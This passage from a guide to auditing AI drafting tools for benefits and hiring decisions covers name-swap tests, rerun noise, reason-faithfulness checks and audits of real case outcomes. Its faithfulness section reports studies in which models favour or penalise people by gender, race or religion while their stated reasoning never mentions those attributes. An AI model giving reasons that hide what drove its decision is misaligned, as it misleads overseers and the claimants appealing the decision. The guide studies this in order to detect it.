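Both tools scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men. This probably puts women at a disadvantage, because a summary sounds more positive when it leaves out illnesses, and councils allocate care according to need. Without the word counts, an auditor could easily have mistaken the higher scores for favoritism toward women.

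The auditor could test the tools more directly by planting a known difference. This would mean taking finished summaries, changing "cannot wash without help" to "needs some help with washing" in half of them, and checking whether the scores change. If a tool's scores don't change, it is of little use for measuring how much summaries understate severity.

Some of Rickman's p-values overstate how certain the results are. The test on themes treats every word as an independent observation, although one summary can repeat the same term several times. The word-level results are more reliable because Rickman also required a difference within documents. Rickman did not rerun identical inputs to measure how much the summaries vary by chance, but the pattern held across several measures and on about 400 invented case notes.

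The larger limits are that the study's results may not hold for today's tools or for real decisions. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the portraits were much shorter than a full care record. Nobody measured whether a social worker who read Gemma's summaries would have given a woman less care. Rickman thinks this could happen, particularly when a manager who has never met the person uses the summary to decide how urgent a case is. That is plausible, and a later visit in person might correct only part of the harm.

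### Whether different wording changes a decision

To test whether differences in wording matter, an auditor can give the summaries to a second model and ask it to decide. Huijzer and Chen (2025) did this in *Discrimination by LLMs*, a project with UWV, the Dutch agency that handles employment and social security benefits. They adapted the 70 requests that Tamkin and colleagues wrote, varying each person's age, gender and background in English and Dutch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarized the requests. A script then masked the words that revealed identity, and a model answered yes or no to the original request from the masked summary.

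The models tended to favor women, younger people and African Americans when they decided directly from the full requests, but almost all of those differences disappeared when they decided from the masked summaries. The one that remained was an age effect in GPT-3.5's English summaries, which could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. The summaries' length, sentiment and similarity to the original text also barely differed between groups.

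This is reassuring evidence about averages, and the method is good because it tests whether a difference in wording has a consequence. But the requests averaged only 120 words, so a model had little to leave out, whereas a hearing transcript can run to hundreds of pages. Huijzer and Chen also looked for consistent advantages, so they would not have noticed if changing a person's identity helped them in one request and hurt them in the next.

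### Nearly a million résumé summaries

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of inconsistency. They built 1,073 résumés from standard US descriptions of job tasks and paired them with real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B) summarized every version twice at temperature zero, producing 982,656 summaries.

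The first three sentences of each summary could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant suited the job, so the researchers could examine facts and evaluation separately. The models had to leave out the applicant's name and write "the applicant" or "they".

An automated fact checker found that the résumé generally supported the factual sentences, whatever the name. One of the researchers read a sample of 50 sentences that the checker had flagged as unsupported. Forty were fair paraphrases and three contained invented facts, which suggests that most of the flags were false alarms. The shares of managerial, technical and other work described differed by less than 2 percentage points between names.

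Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the facts stay largely stable. That is fair as a description of accuracy, but their checks could not detect the problem Rickman found in Gemma. Fact-checking a summary does not reveal what it leaves out, and the researchers did not compare which tasks each version mentioned. Changing the name altered the wording of the third factual sentence at least as much as that of the evaluative sentence, even after allowing for variation between reruns. Some of that change could come from the model selecting different facts.

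The researchers used separate tools to score the evaluative sentence for subjectivity and for agency, meaning how strongly it presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. They called a shift in score large if it exceeded 95 percent of the shifts between two runs under the same name, so reruns alone produce a large shift 5 percent of the time. In Gemma's summaries, swapping between the most affected pair of groups produced a large shift in agency 9.7 percent of the time. Llama and Qwen showed smaller increases, and GPT-4o-mini showed hardly any, with a maximum of 5.3 percent. The shifts went up about as often as down.

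A recruiter might not notice these differences in wording. For a chief executive's job, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. The agency scores for the two sentences were 0.08 and 0.90, which seems far too large a gap for such a small change in phrasing. A standard sentiment tool found almost no difference between groups.

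To test for consequences, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The main test used 5,000 sets of eight summaries by Gemma. The judges rated the résumé itself, then the evaluative sentence alone, then the full summary. If k of the eight versions score at least 6, the share of pairs with opposite outcomes is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

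because eight versions make 28 pairs. If seven versions pass and one fails, for example, the flip rate is 25 percent.

| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge | Sets with scores 2 or more points apart (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% / 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% / 20.6% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% / 8.3% |

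Comparing group averages would have missed this almost entirely. When GPT-4o-mini judged the evaluative sentence alone, the average scores for all eight groups fell between 6.28 and 6.32. Yet in one set out of seven, two versions of the same applicant scored at least 2 points apart. Gains and losses canceled out across résumés, much as they did in GPT-oss-120b's interview decisions.

The averages differed a little more when the judge read the résumé instead of the summary, ranging from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. Nghiem and colleagues say that summarizing turns directional bias into instability. A simpler explanation for the drop in directional bias is that the résumé shows the applicant's name and the summary doesn't. A judge reading the summary can react to the name only through any traces it left in the wording.

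The full summary is also closer to what a recruiter would read, and it was far more stable than the evaluative sentence alone. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full summary produced fewer flips than the résumé did. The figures of 9 to 10 percent are mainly a reason for caution about tools that pass on a short verdict without the facts behind it. The study included no human recruiters, so it doesn't show how people would respond to either version.

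### Separate the effect of names from rerun noise

The flip rates also include rerun noise, and Nghiem and colleagues don't report how much of it there was in the hiring test.

Out of every 100 résumé-and-job combinations that Gemma summarized, about 26 had a large shift in agency between at least two of the names. About 21 of those 26 also had a large shift between two runs under the same name. If the two kinds of shift were unrelated, only five or six would have had both. Across all the models and both measures, 72 to 88 percent of the combinations that shifted between names also shifted under the same name, so swapping the name mostly affects combinations whose summaries already vary from run to run.

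The remaining 12 to 28 percent can't be attributed entirely to names, because each file had 28 comparisons between names and only eight between reruns, so the name swaps had more chances to produce a large shift. GPT-4o-mini had the largest remainder for agency, 28 percent, even though swapping names barely raised its rate of large shifts for any pair of groups. The increase from 5 to 9.7 percent in Gemma's summaries is better evidence of a name effect, because both rates come from comparing one pair at a time.

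Even that increase may not be due to race. The researchers used one surname per racial group, so swaps between races changed both the first name and the surname, while swaps within a race changed only the first name. They attribute the greater number of large shifts in swaps between races to the demographic contrast, but the extra changed word could also explain it. Changing both names within a racial group would have tested that explanation.

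Large shifts in wording were more likely when a résumé listed more jobs and usually less likely when it matched the posting well. The wording varied most where the model had more material to choose from and the answer was less clear. Appeals that depend on "good cause" often have both features.

### Disparate treatment, arbitrariness or noise

If the housekeeper has a 50 percent chance of a favorable draft under either name, any difference between runs is random variation rather than disparate treatment. Chance is still a poor way to decide whether someone gets benefits, and an agency that knows its drafts vary this way will find it hard to defend the result as reasoned.

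Suppose her chance is 60 percent under a man's name and 40 percent under a woman's, and the numbers are reversed in the next file. The averages for men and women are then equal, and the flip rate is only 4 points above the noise floor, even though the name changes each person's chance by 20 points.

Errors that favor men and women equally often don't excuse a tool that changes individual outcomes because of what a name signals. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Bostock*, using the example of an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine. That employer may treat men and women equally as groups, but it has fired two individuals partly because of sex, which the Court said doubles its exposure under Title VII.

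If swapping names that signal the same race changes as many drafts as swapping names that signal different races, the tool's behavior is arbitrary, but a claimant would find it hard to prove race discrimination.

Nghiem and colleagues prefer the term "arbitrariness." They argue that arbitrariness violates counterfactual fairness and harms people even when no group loses on average. They cite *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), in which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually morally wrong in itself but becomes a serious concern when many institutions rely on the same system and shut the same person out everywhere.

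That argument applies much better to a stable reaction to a name than to noise. If a model reliably writes a weaker assessment of one applicant, every employer that uses it could reject her. If the assessment was weak by chance, her next application may get a better one. A benefits claimant is in a worse position because she has one agency and usually one draft, so chance alone can cost her the money.

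On the published evidence, most of the instability in the résumé study looks like noise. Three of the four models also seem to show a smaller name effect, but there is no clear proof that race or sex caused it. An auditor can get a firmer answer by running perhaps 50 unstable files 20 times each under several names from each group. The tool is treating a person differently because of what the name signals if the file's results differ more between groups than between names within a group, and the difference recurs in new runs, but not if the results differ just as much within groups.

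### Separate facts from evaluation and rerun unstable cases

Nghiem and colleagues propose splitting drafting into two steps. The first would extract the facts with a system the agency has validated, and the second would write the evaluation under style rules. The agency would monitor the first step for accuracy and the second for extreme wording.

Using two steps makes an audit easier because the auditor can tell which step introduced a difference. It would not have prevented the omissions Rickman found with Gemma, because those would occur in the extraction step, and the second step could not restore a missing diagnosis. The agency would need to test the extraction for completeness as well as accuracy. It could also drop the evaluative sentence and leave that judgment to the caseworker. The hiring test didn't include summaries with only the facts, so it isn't known how much more stable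 they would be.

The researchers also propose running each case again with the same name and sending it to a person if the two drafts differ sharply. The agency wouldn't need to know anyone's race or sex. They say this would catch roughly three-quarters of the cases where a name swap causes a large shift, based on the overlap between those cases and the ones that change when rerun with the same name.

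An agency should expect less from one extra run. The overlap figures count a file as unstable if reruns differed under any of the eight names, but a real claimant has only one name. A single rerun exceeds the threshold 5 percent of the time by definition, while 22 to 29 percent of files had a large shift between names, so one rerun could catch at most about a fifth of them. More reruns would catch more, but they would require more computing and give people more cases to review. Rerunning drafts is still worthwhile, because a claimant whose draft changes from run to run deserves a closer look whatever the reason.

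### A coding sheet for one pair of drafts

The measures above work best on thousands of drafts. For a few hundred, trained coders can look for the specific things that matter in a benefits case. Suppose the tool writes these two drafts from the same transcript.

**Draft A, under a woman's name:** "The claimant was upset about a change to her schedule and left without giving notice. She claims she asked for day shifts. She mentioned caring for her mother. The referee may wish to consider whether she had good cause."

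**Draft B, under a man's name:** "The claimant could not work nights because his mother had a stroke and cannot be alone. He asked twice for day shifts, and the manager refused. He left without giving notice. The referee may wish to consider whether he had good cause."

Before anyone sees the drafts, someone who knows the law lists the facts in the transcript that bear on the decision, and the auditor writes down which codes would hurt a claimant. Coders then receive the drafts with names and gendered words neutralized, and no coder sees both versions of a case. The auditor also mixes in some drafts from rerunning a case under the same name, without telling the coders which ones they are.

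| Item | Codes | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's stroke | Stated, vague or missing | Vague | Stated |
| Requests for day shifts | Stated, vague or missing | Vague (number missing) | Stated |
| Manager's refusal | Stated, vague or missing | Missing | Stated |
| Failure to give notice | Stated, vague or missing | Stated | Stated |
| Seriousness of the care need | 0 (not mentioned) to 3 (cannot be alone) | 1 | 3 |
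| Treatment of the claimant's testimony | Accepted, attributed neutrally or doubted | Doubted ("claims") | Accepted |
| Main reason given for leaving | Claimant's preference, outside cause or unclear | Claimant's preference | Outside cause |
| Words about emotion or character | Copy them out | "Upset" | None |
| Statements the transcript doesn't support | Copy them out | None | None |
| Recommendation | Approve, deny, modify or unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

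The recommendation and the one fact that counts against the claimant are the same in both drafts, but almost everything that helps her is weaker or missing in Draft A.

One pair can't show whether the name caused the difference, since another run under the woman's name might have produced something like Draft B. Across many files, the auditor can treat each item like an approval decision. For example, they can count how often only the woman's draft omits the manager's refusal and how often only the man's does, then compare both counts with the reruns. For appeals about good cause, the best main test to choose in advance is probably whether the draft states the claimant's main reason for leaving.

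## Check whether the stated reasons can be trusted

When a draft cites the housekeeper's failure to give notice, that may not be why the tool recommended denial. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons reflect what determined its output. An auditor may find the stated reasons in three texts.

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor might hope to learn from it which facts influenced the recommendation, including facts missing from the draft.

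A caseworker can also ask the model afterwards why it recommended denial. The explanation might include a general rule, such as "no notice means no good cause", that the auditor can test on other files.

The official reasons are those in the ruling the claimant receives. They have to match the evidence and the law, and she can use them to decide what to dispute if she appeals. An auditor can check whether they are accurate and consistent without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

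*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete reasons, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound reasons, which cite something that didn't. Hidden disparate treatment would make the reasons incomplete. Unsound reasons can also hurt a claimant, who may use her appeal to dispute a point that didn't influence the decision.

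### Why silence about race or sex proves little

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models questions about two people who differed in an attribute such as race or gender. The questions had no clear answer but included weak evidence, such as what each person was doing. Models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and then justified the choice with the weak evidence, without mentioning the attribute.

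In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. In one, it favored the younger woman for her problem-solving skills, and in another, it favored the older woman for her likely experience.

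This is one question put to an old model, but either explanation looks reasonable until the auditor sees the other.

Telling a model to ignore something may make its explanations less likely to acknowledge that thing's influence. Luo and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for chance, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23 for naming the hint as a reason. When the prompt told it to disregard the user's opinion, the score fell to 0.02. An instruction not to consider race could have a similar effect, but they didn't test that.

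A model's general statements of principle are even weaker evidence of how it decides. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two invented immigrants 10,000 times, using nine attributes such as education, job plans and gender. GPT-3.5's answer in a separate interview was that gender "should not influence immigration decisions". But other things being equal, GPT-3.5 was 16.8 percent less likely to choose men, and GPT-4 was 25.5 percent less likely.

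Those figures are gaps in percentage points. The published coefficients imply that, between a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman about 58 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 63 percent, compared with about 53 percent for the people in the original human experiment. Gender had little effect compared with a job offer, so it would mostly have decided close cases.

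The interviews also indicated a bias against some applicants that didn't appear in the model's choices. GPT-4's answers suggested extra security checks for applicants from Iraq and Sudan, but its choices slightly favored them over comparable applicants from India.

### Realistic hiring details and undisclosed differences

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that look fair under a short prompt remain fair under a realistic one. They used 111 real résumés for IT jobs and changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

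Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less when they gave four open-weight models short prompts. They then added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the added details when they answered only yes or no.

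The gaps reached 15 points under certain instructions. Their direction was the same in every setting. The gender gaps, which favored women, were generally smaller. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in their answers, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. An agency therefore can't assume that requiring reasons makes a tool fairer.

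Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it wherever a commercial model showed a significant racial or gender gap. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. They found no mention of race or gender as an influence there either, although the model's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants.

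In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. The two responses stated almost the same facts but weighed them differently. Both listed the engineering degree, long experience and supervisory work, and both noted the military background and unpolished format. The model concluded that "the core IT skills are transferable" for Williams, but cited the format and military background as grounds for rejecting Baker.

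Their remedy alters the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to define a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model processed a résumé, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

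$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the activation stays the same.

This reduced the gaps in the open-weight models to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only cue was a college, such as Morehouse instead of Emory, even though the researchers had derived the directions from short synthetic texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

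The edit may also change decisions for reasons unrelated to the gap between groups. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Closing even an 11-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would lift the average of two equal-sized groups by only 5.5 points. An agency would need to check whether the additional approvals were correct.

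The method requires access to the model's internals, so an agency that rents a hosted model would need the supplier to apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their results don't show whether the remaining reasons become more faithful.

### Finding influences that models fail to mention

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for other influences. A language model reads 30 files and proposes features that might affect decisions. For each feature, the system writes two versions of many files, one with the feature present or strengthened and one with it absent or reversed, and uses McNemar's test to see whether one version does better. It then checks the reasoning in cases where the decision changed, and flags the feature as an unmentioned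 influence if the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30 percent of them.

The tests covered seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. All the unmentioned gender effects favored women, and all the race effects favored minority groups. The effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 points. In the loan task, two Gemma models approved applications 3 to 5 points more often when the applicant appeared proficient in English or the application was more formal. A benefits office would have good reason to test for both.

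Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for loan applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason for rejecting one, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed.

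The researchers tested the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply known biases. The system found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state.

The system sets aside influences that a model states in its reasoning, which suits a search for hidden influences but would be a mistake in an audit for disparate treatment. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. The system counts a dismissal as a mention, so it can filter out an attribute that the model called irrelevant but still used. An auditor should report every effect of a protected attribute, then report separately whether the reasoning disclosed it.

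### Explanations can still help predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations contain useful information. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations in areas such as health and employment. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, both with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

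$$NSG = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy in predicting a model's answers from 70 to 80 percent, it eliminates a third of the errors, and the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.33. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model's own explanations contained some information about how it decides.

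However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

These findings are compatible with the hiring studies, because an explanation can describe the criteria that settle most cases and still omit an attribute that changes the decision in 3 of 100. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, changing a person's education made explanations more likely to mislead, but changing sex, race or age did not. Explanations are therefore a good source of rules to test, but they can't rule out disparate treatment.

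### When a protected attribute belongs in the reasons

Searching for words such as "pregnant" or "disabled" in the stated reasons will also flag drafts that use those facts properly. Suppose the housekeeper quit because her doctor told her to avoid heavy lifting during pregnancy and the hotel refused to change her duties. A ruling on whether she had good cause has to mention the pregnancy. The same applies to a disability when an applicant needs an adjustment.

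Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses patients for heart disease. If its assessment changes when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation should mention age. Omitting age would make the explanation less honest but would not change the assessment.

A coder should mark whether a draft uses the attribute as relevant evidence, as a generalization, or only to say that it doesn't matter. For example, "Her doctor restricted lifting, and the hotel offered no other work" uses evidence about the claimant, while "She is pregnant and is therefore unlikely to be available for work" relies on a generalization about pregnant women. Banning words that refer to the attribute would have the same drawbacks as redacting them from the file.

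### Test the reasons against other files and the record

Coders can list the grounds in each draft and compare them across the swapped versions of a file, even when both versions get the same recommendation. Suppose 300 files end in denial under both names. In 42 of them, only the woman's draft cites the lack of notice, and in 21, only the man's does. McNemar's test gives (42 − 21)² / 63 = 7.0, a p-value of about 0.008. As with recommendations, the auditor also needs reruns under the same name.

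*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) is an example of how comparing explanations across groups can go wrong. Five models received 80 pairs of prompts about different people and explained decisions that the prompts had already fixed. All eight measures of the explanations, such as length and hedging, showed statistically significant disparities. But Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its size was greater than zero. Almost any two texts differ somewhat, so two names from the same group could also have produced a significant result.

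A reviewer can check each factual claim in a stated reason against the case file and mark it as supported, contradicted or missing from the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose between candidate answers to quiz questions and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

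A model can also invent a difference between people when the evidence shows none. In an example from *Acmite* (2026), a model continued a story about a woman and a man with identical interview scores. It gave the woman "exceptional creativity" and the man strong analytical skills, then had the committee hire her for being innovative. Invented details are normal in a story, but a reviewer should reject them in a hiring assessment.

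The auditor can turn a stated reason into a rule, such as "leaving without notice counts against good cause", and check whether the tool applies it the same way whatever name is on the case. Suppose the tool approves 60 percent of women who gave notice and 40 percent of women who didn't, while the figures for men are 60 and 55 percent. Missing notice lowers the approval rate by 20 points for women and 5 for men, so the tool is applying the rule more harshly to women. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found a related pattern in which a model gave little weight to gender and ethnicity overall, but its scoring still varied with both.

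An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the draft cites a lack of notice, for example, the auditor can add notice to the file and run it again. A control version should contain an equally long but irrelevant addition. Rastogi used this design, adding a fact that a model had cited as missing. In the first group of three models, the relevant sentence produced a favorable answer in 25 cases where the irrelevant one didn't, and the reverse happened in 7.

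That result didn't recur reliably in a second group of models. In another run, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to a profile the model hadn't mentioned. Without the control, an auditor could mistake the effect of any edit for the effect of the cited reason.

A cited fact can also matter even if changing it leaves the outcome the same, because another ground may be enough for denial by itself. The auditor should therefore change the grounds separately and together.

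The opposite edit is to remove everything the explanation doesn't cite and ask the model again. If the recommendation changes, something uncited probably influenced it. Luo and colleagues propose replacing the first answer with the second as a remedy. In their hint experiment, this raised the correlation between what influenced Qwen3.5-9B and what its explanations cited from 0.27 to 0.87. It would be dangerous in a benefits case, though, because if the first draft overlooked the mother's stroke, the remedy would remove the stroke from the file before the model answered again.

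### Two denials on different grounds

Suppose the housekeeper gave no notice and never asked her brother, who lives nearby, to stay with their mother at night. The tool recommends denial under both names.

**Under a woman's name:** "The claimant left without giving notice and so did not give the employer a chance to resolve the problem."

Under a man's name, the draft decision read, "The claimant did not ask his brother to provide care at night and so did not try a reasonable alternative to leaving."

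Either ground is plausible, and the record supports both facts. But both facts appear in both files, so the evidence doesn't explain why the drafts cite different ones. The auditor runs each version 100 times, with these invented results:

| Change to the file | Denials, woman's name | Denials, man's name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 78 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 78 | 79 |
| Claimant gave two weeks' notice | 76 | 75 |
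| Claimant asked the brother, who could not help | 45 | 44 |
| Both notice and the request to the brother | 42 | 41 |

Under both names, the brother affects the decision a great deal and notice affects it little. In the unchanged file, 49 of the 80 denials under the woman's name cite notice as the main ground, compared with 20 of the 78 under the man's name. The tool therefore denies the man and the woman at nearly the same rate but gives the woman the less faithful reason more often.

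That difference could cause her to lose her appeal. The man knows to bring evidence that his brother works nights, while the woman may bring a text message warning her manager that she was about to quit, which would barely change the tool's recommendation. The auditor would need to find the same pattern in other files and under other names before attributing it to sex.

### No agreed standard for equally good reasons

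Even these tests don't show what happened inside the model when it wrote the original draft. Each edited file leads to a new decision, and Rastogi accepts that a different outcome doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the original decision.

Researchers also have no agreed standard for when two different reasons are equally good. Veldanda measured length, tone, hedging, complexity and how much an explanation changed with the decision, but left out factual correctness because checking it would have required expert labels. Two reasons can match on all five measures and still differ in how well they help someone appeal, and equally useful reasons can be worded differently.

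An agency can set its own standard before the audit. It could require each draft denial to name the main fact that would have changed the result, cite the evidence for it, and apply the same rule to everyone. Reviewers could then judge each draft without knowing the claimant's group. In the example, the man's draft would probably meet the first requirement, and the woman's would not.

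## Audit the outcomes of real cases

A name-swap test shows how a tool's output changes when an auditor alters one detail of a file, but not what happened to people whose cases the agency has already decided. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's findings hold only for the interface and wording it tested. A live system also includes transcription errors, the earlier appeals that the tool looks up, and the caseworker's edits, and records of real cases reflect all of these. They can also reveal a disparity that nobody thought to test for, such as one that arises because the tool misreads phone photos and one group submits more of them.

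A gap in approval rates could come from the caseworkers, the law or the mix of cases as well as from the tool. An auditor has to rule out the other causes before attributing the gap to the tool.

### The records an audit needs

For each case, the auditor needs the model's original draft, the final decision, the claimant's protected attributes, and a credible judgment of whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit.

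Software that overwrites the draft when a caseworker edits it destroys part of this evidence. Suppose the tool recommends approval for 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, and caseworkers then approve 60 and 58 percent. The final decisions show a gap of 2 points, although the drafts had a gap of 10. Women depended on caseworkers to correct the drafts, and caseworkers might have less time to do so in a busier month.

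The agency should also record the model version, the prompt and anything the tool looked up, because a supplier may update the model partway through the year. Decisions made before the agency adopted the tool provide a useful baseline. If the gap between groups was already 6 points and stayed there, the tool may have reproduced an old disparity, though a change in the caseload over the same period could make this comparison misleading.

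### Finding out who was entitled

A benefits agency can have an expert reopen a denied claim and work out whether the person qualified, whereas an employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have performed.

**Expert re-review** is the best source if the agency can afford it. The auditor draws random samples of approvals and denials from each group. Reviewers decide each case from the full record without seeing the draft or the signed decision, since either could sway them. As when coding the drafts, two reviewers should decide some cases independently, and the auditor should report any disagreement about "good cause".

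Reviewing decided cases again can uncover large-scale failures. Michigan's MiDAS system, an earlier program for detecting unemployment fraud, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. Blake reports that when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93 percent did not involve fraud. Differences in error rates between groups are harder to detect. If reviewers check 100 denials from each of two groups and find 10 percent wrong in one and 15 percent in the other, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 14 points. With 500 denials from each group, it runs from about 1 to 9 points.

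**Quality-control samples** already exist in some programs. In SNAP, the federal food benefit, states review a random sample of participating households every month and a separate sample of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or terminated, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC, 2026), an anti-hunger group, explains that reviewers spend much longer on each case than frontline staff and often have data those staff lacked. Reviewers may therefore find errors that neither the tool nor the caseworker could have found in the file. Some errors are trivial. FRAC gives the example of a rent form without the landlord's phone number, which counts as an error even though the household received the right amount.

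A recorded denial is weak evidence that someone was ineligible. Cook, Cox and East analyzed one state's SNAP records from 2011 to 2022 in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026). The paper is from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors easier access to benefits. The state denied 63 percent of new applicants, and 56 percent of those denials were procedural, such as for not completing a required step. At renewal, the state denied 39 percent of participants with no earnings in the previous year, and 82 percent of those denials were procedural. Most of these people probably still qualified. An auditor who treated the state's decisions as correct would count a model as accurate for denying them too.

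**Appeals** take the auditor almost no work, because someone has already re-examined the case. But they cover only the denials that people contest, and groups may differ in how often they appeal. Suppose an agency denies 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 of the denials in each group are wrong. In group A, half of the wrongly denied people appeal and win. In group B, only a fifth do, perhaps because fewer of them have a lawyer or can miss a day's work. The agency then reverses 50 of group A's denials (5 percent) and 20 of group B's (2 percent), although it made the same number of errors in each group.

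Comparing reversal rates can even make the group with more wrongful denials look better treated. If the agency had wrongly denied 200 people in group B, it would have reversed 40 denials, or 4 percent. That is below group A's 5 percent, even though group B had twice as many wrongful denials. To check for this, the auditor can have experts re-review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

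Nevada's tool drafts the appeal rulings themselves, so the available outcomes come from the district court. Because that court defers to referees on questions of fact, a low reversal rate would not show that the tool's findings were sound.

### When race or sex is missing

Many agencies don't know the race of everyone they serve. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) notes that federal data on unemployment claimants had substantial gaps in the race field during the pandemic. For the Texas teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported race or sex, so they coded both by watching the interview videos. This method records how an applicant looks to a coder, which may differ from how the applicant identifies. It also requires video, which a benefits office usually doesn't have.

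A common alternative in the United States is to estimate race from surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial makeup of people with the surname and updates it with the neighborhood:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

For example, suppose half the people with a claimant's surname are Black and half are White. The claimant's neighborhood is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its White residents. The odds that the claimant is Black are then 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

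Random errors in these labels make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an agency denies 30 percent of 1,000 Black claimants and 20 percent of 1,000 White claimants, and the method mislabels a fifth of each group as the other. The denial rate is then 28 percent among people labeled Black and 22 percent among those labeled White, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10.

But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly White areas. Suppose it correctly labels all the White claimants but only 600 of the Black claimants. Those 600 live in segregated neighborhoods and have a denial rate of 36 percent. The other 400, whom it labels White, have a rate of 21 percent. The measured gap is now nearly 16 points, although the true gap is still 10. Overstating the gap in this way is especially likely if the tool reacts to addresses.

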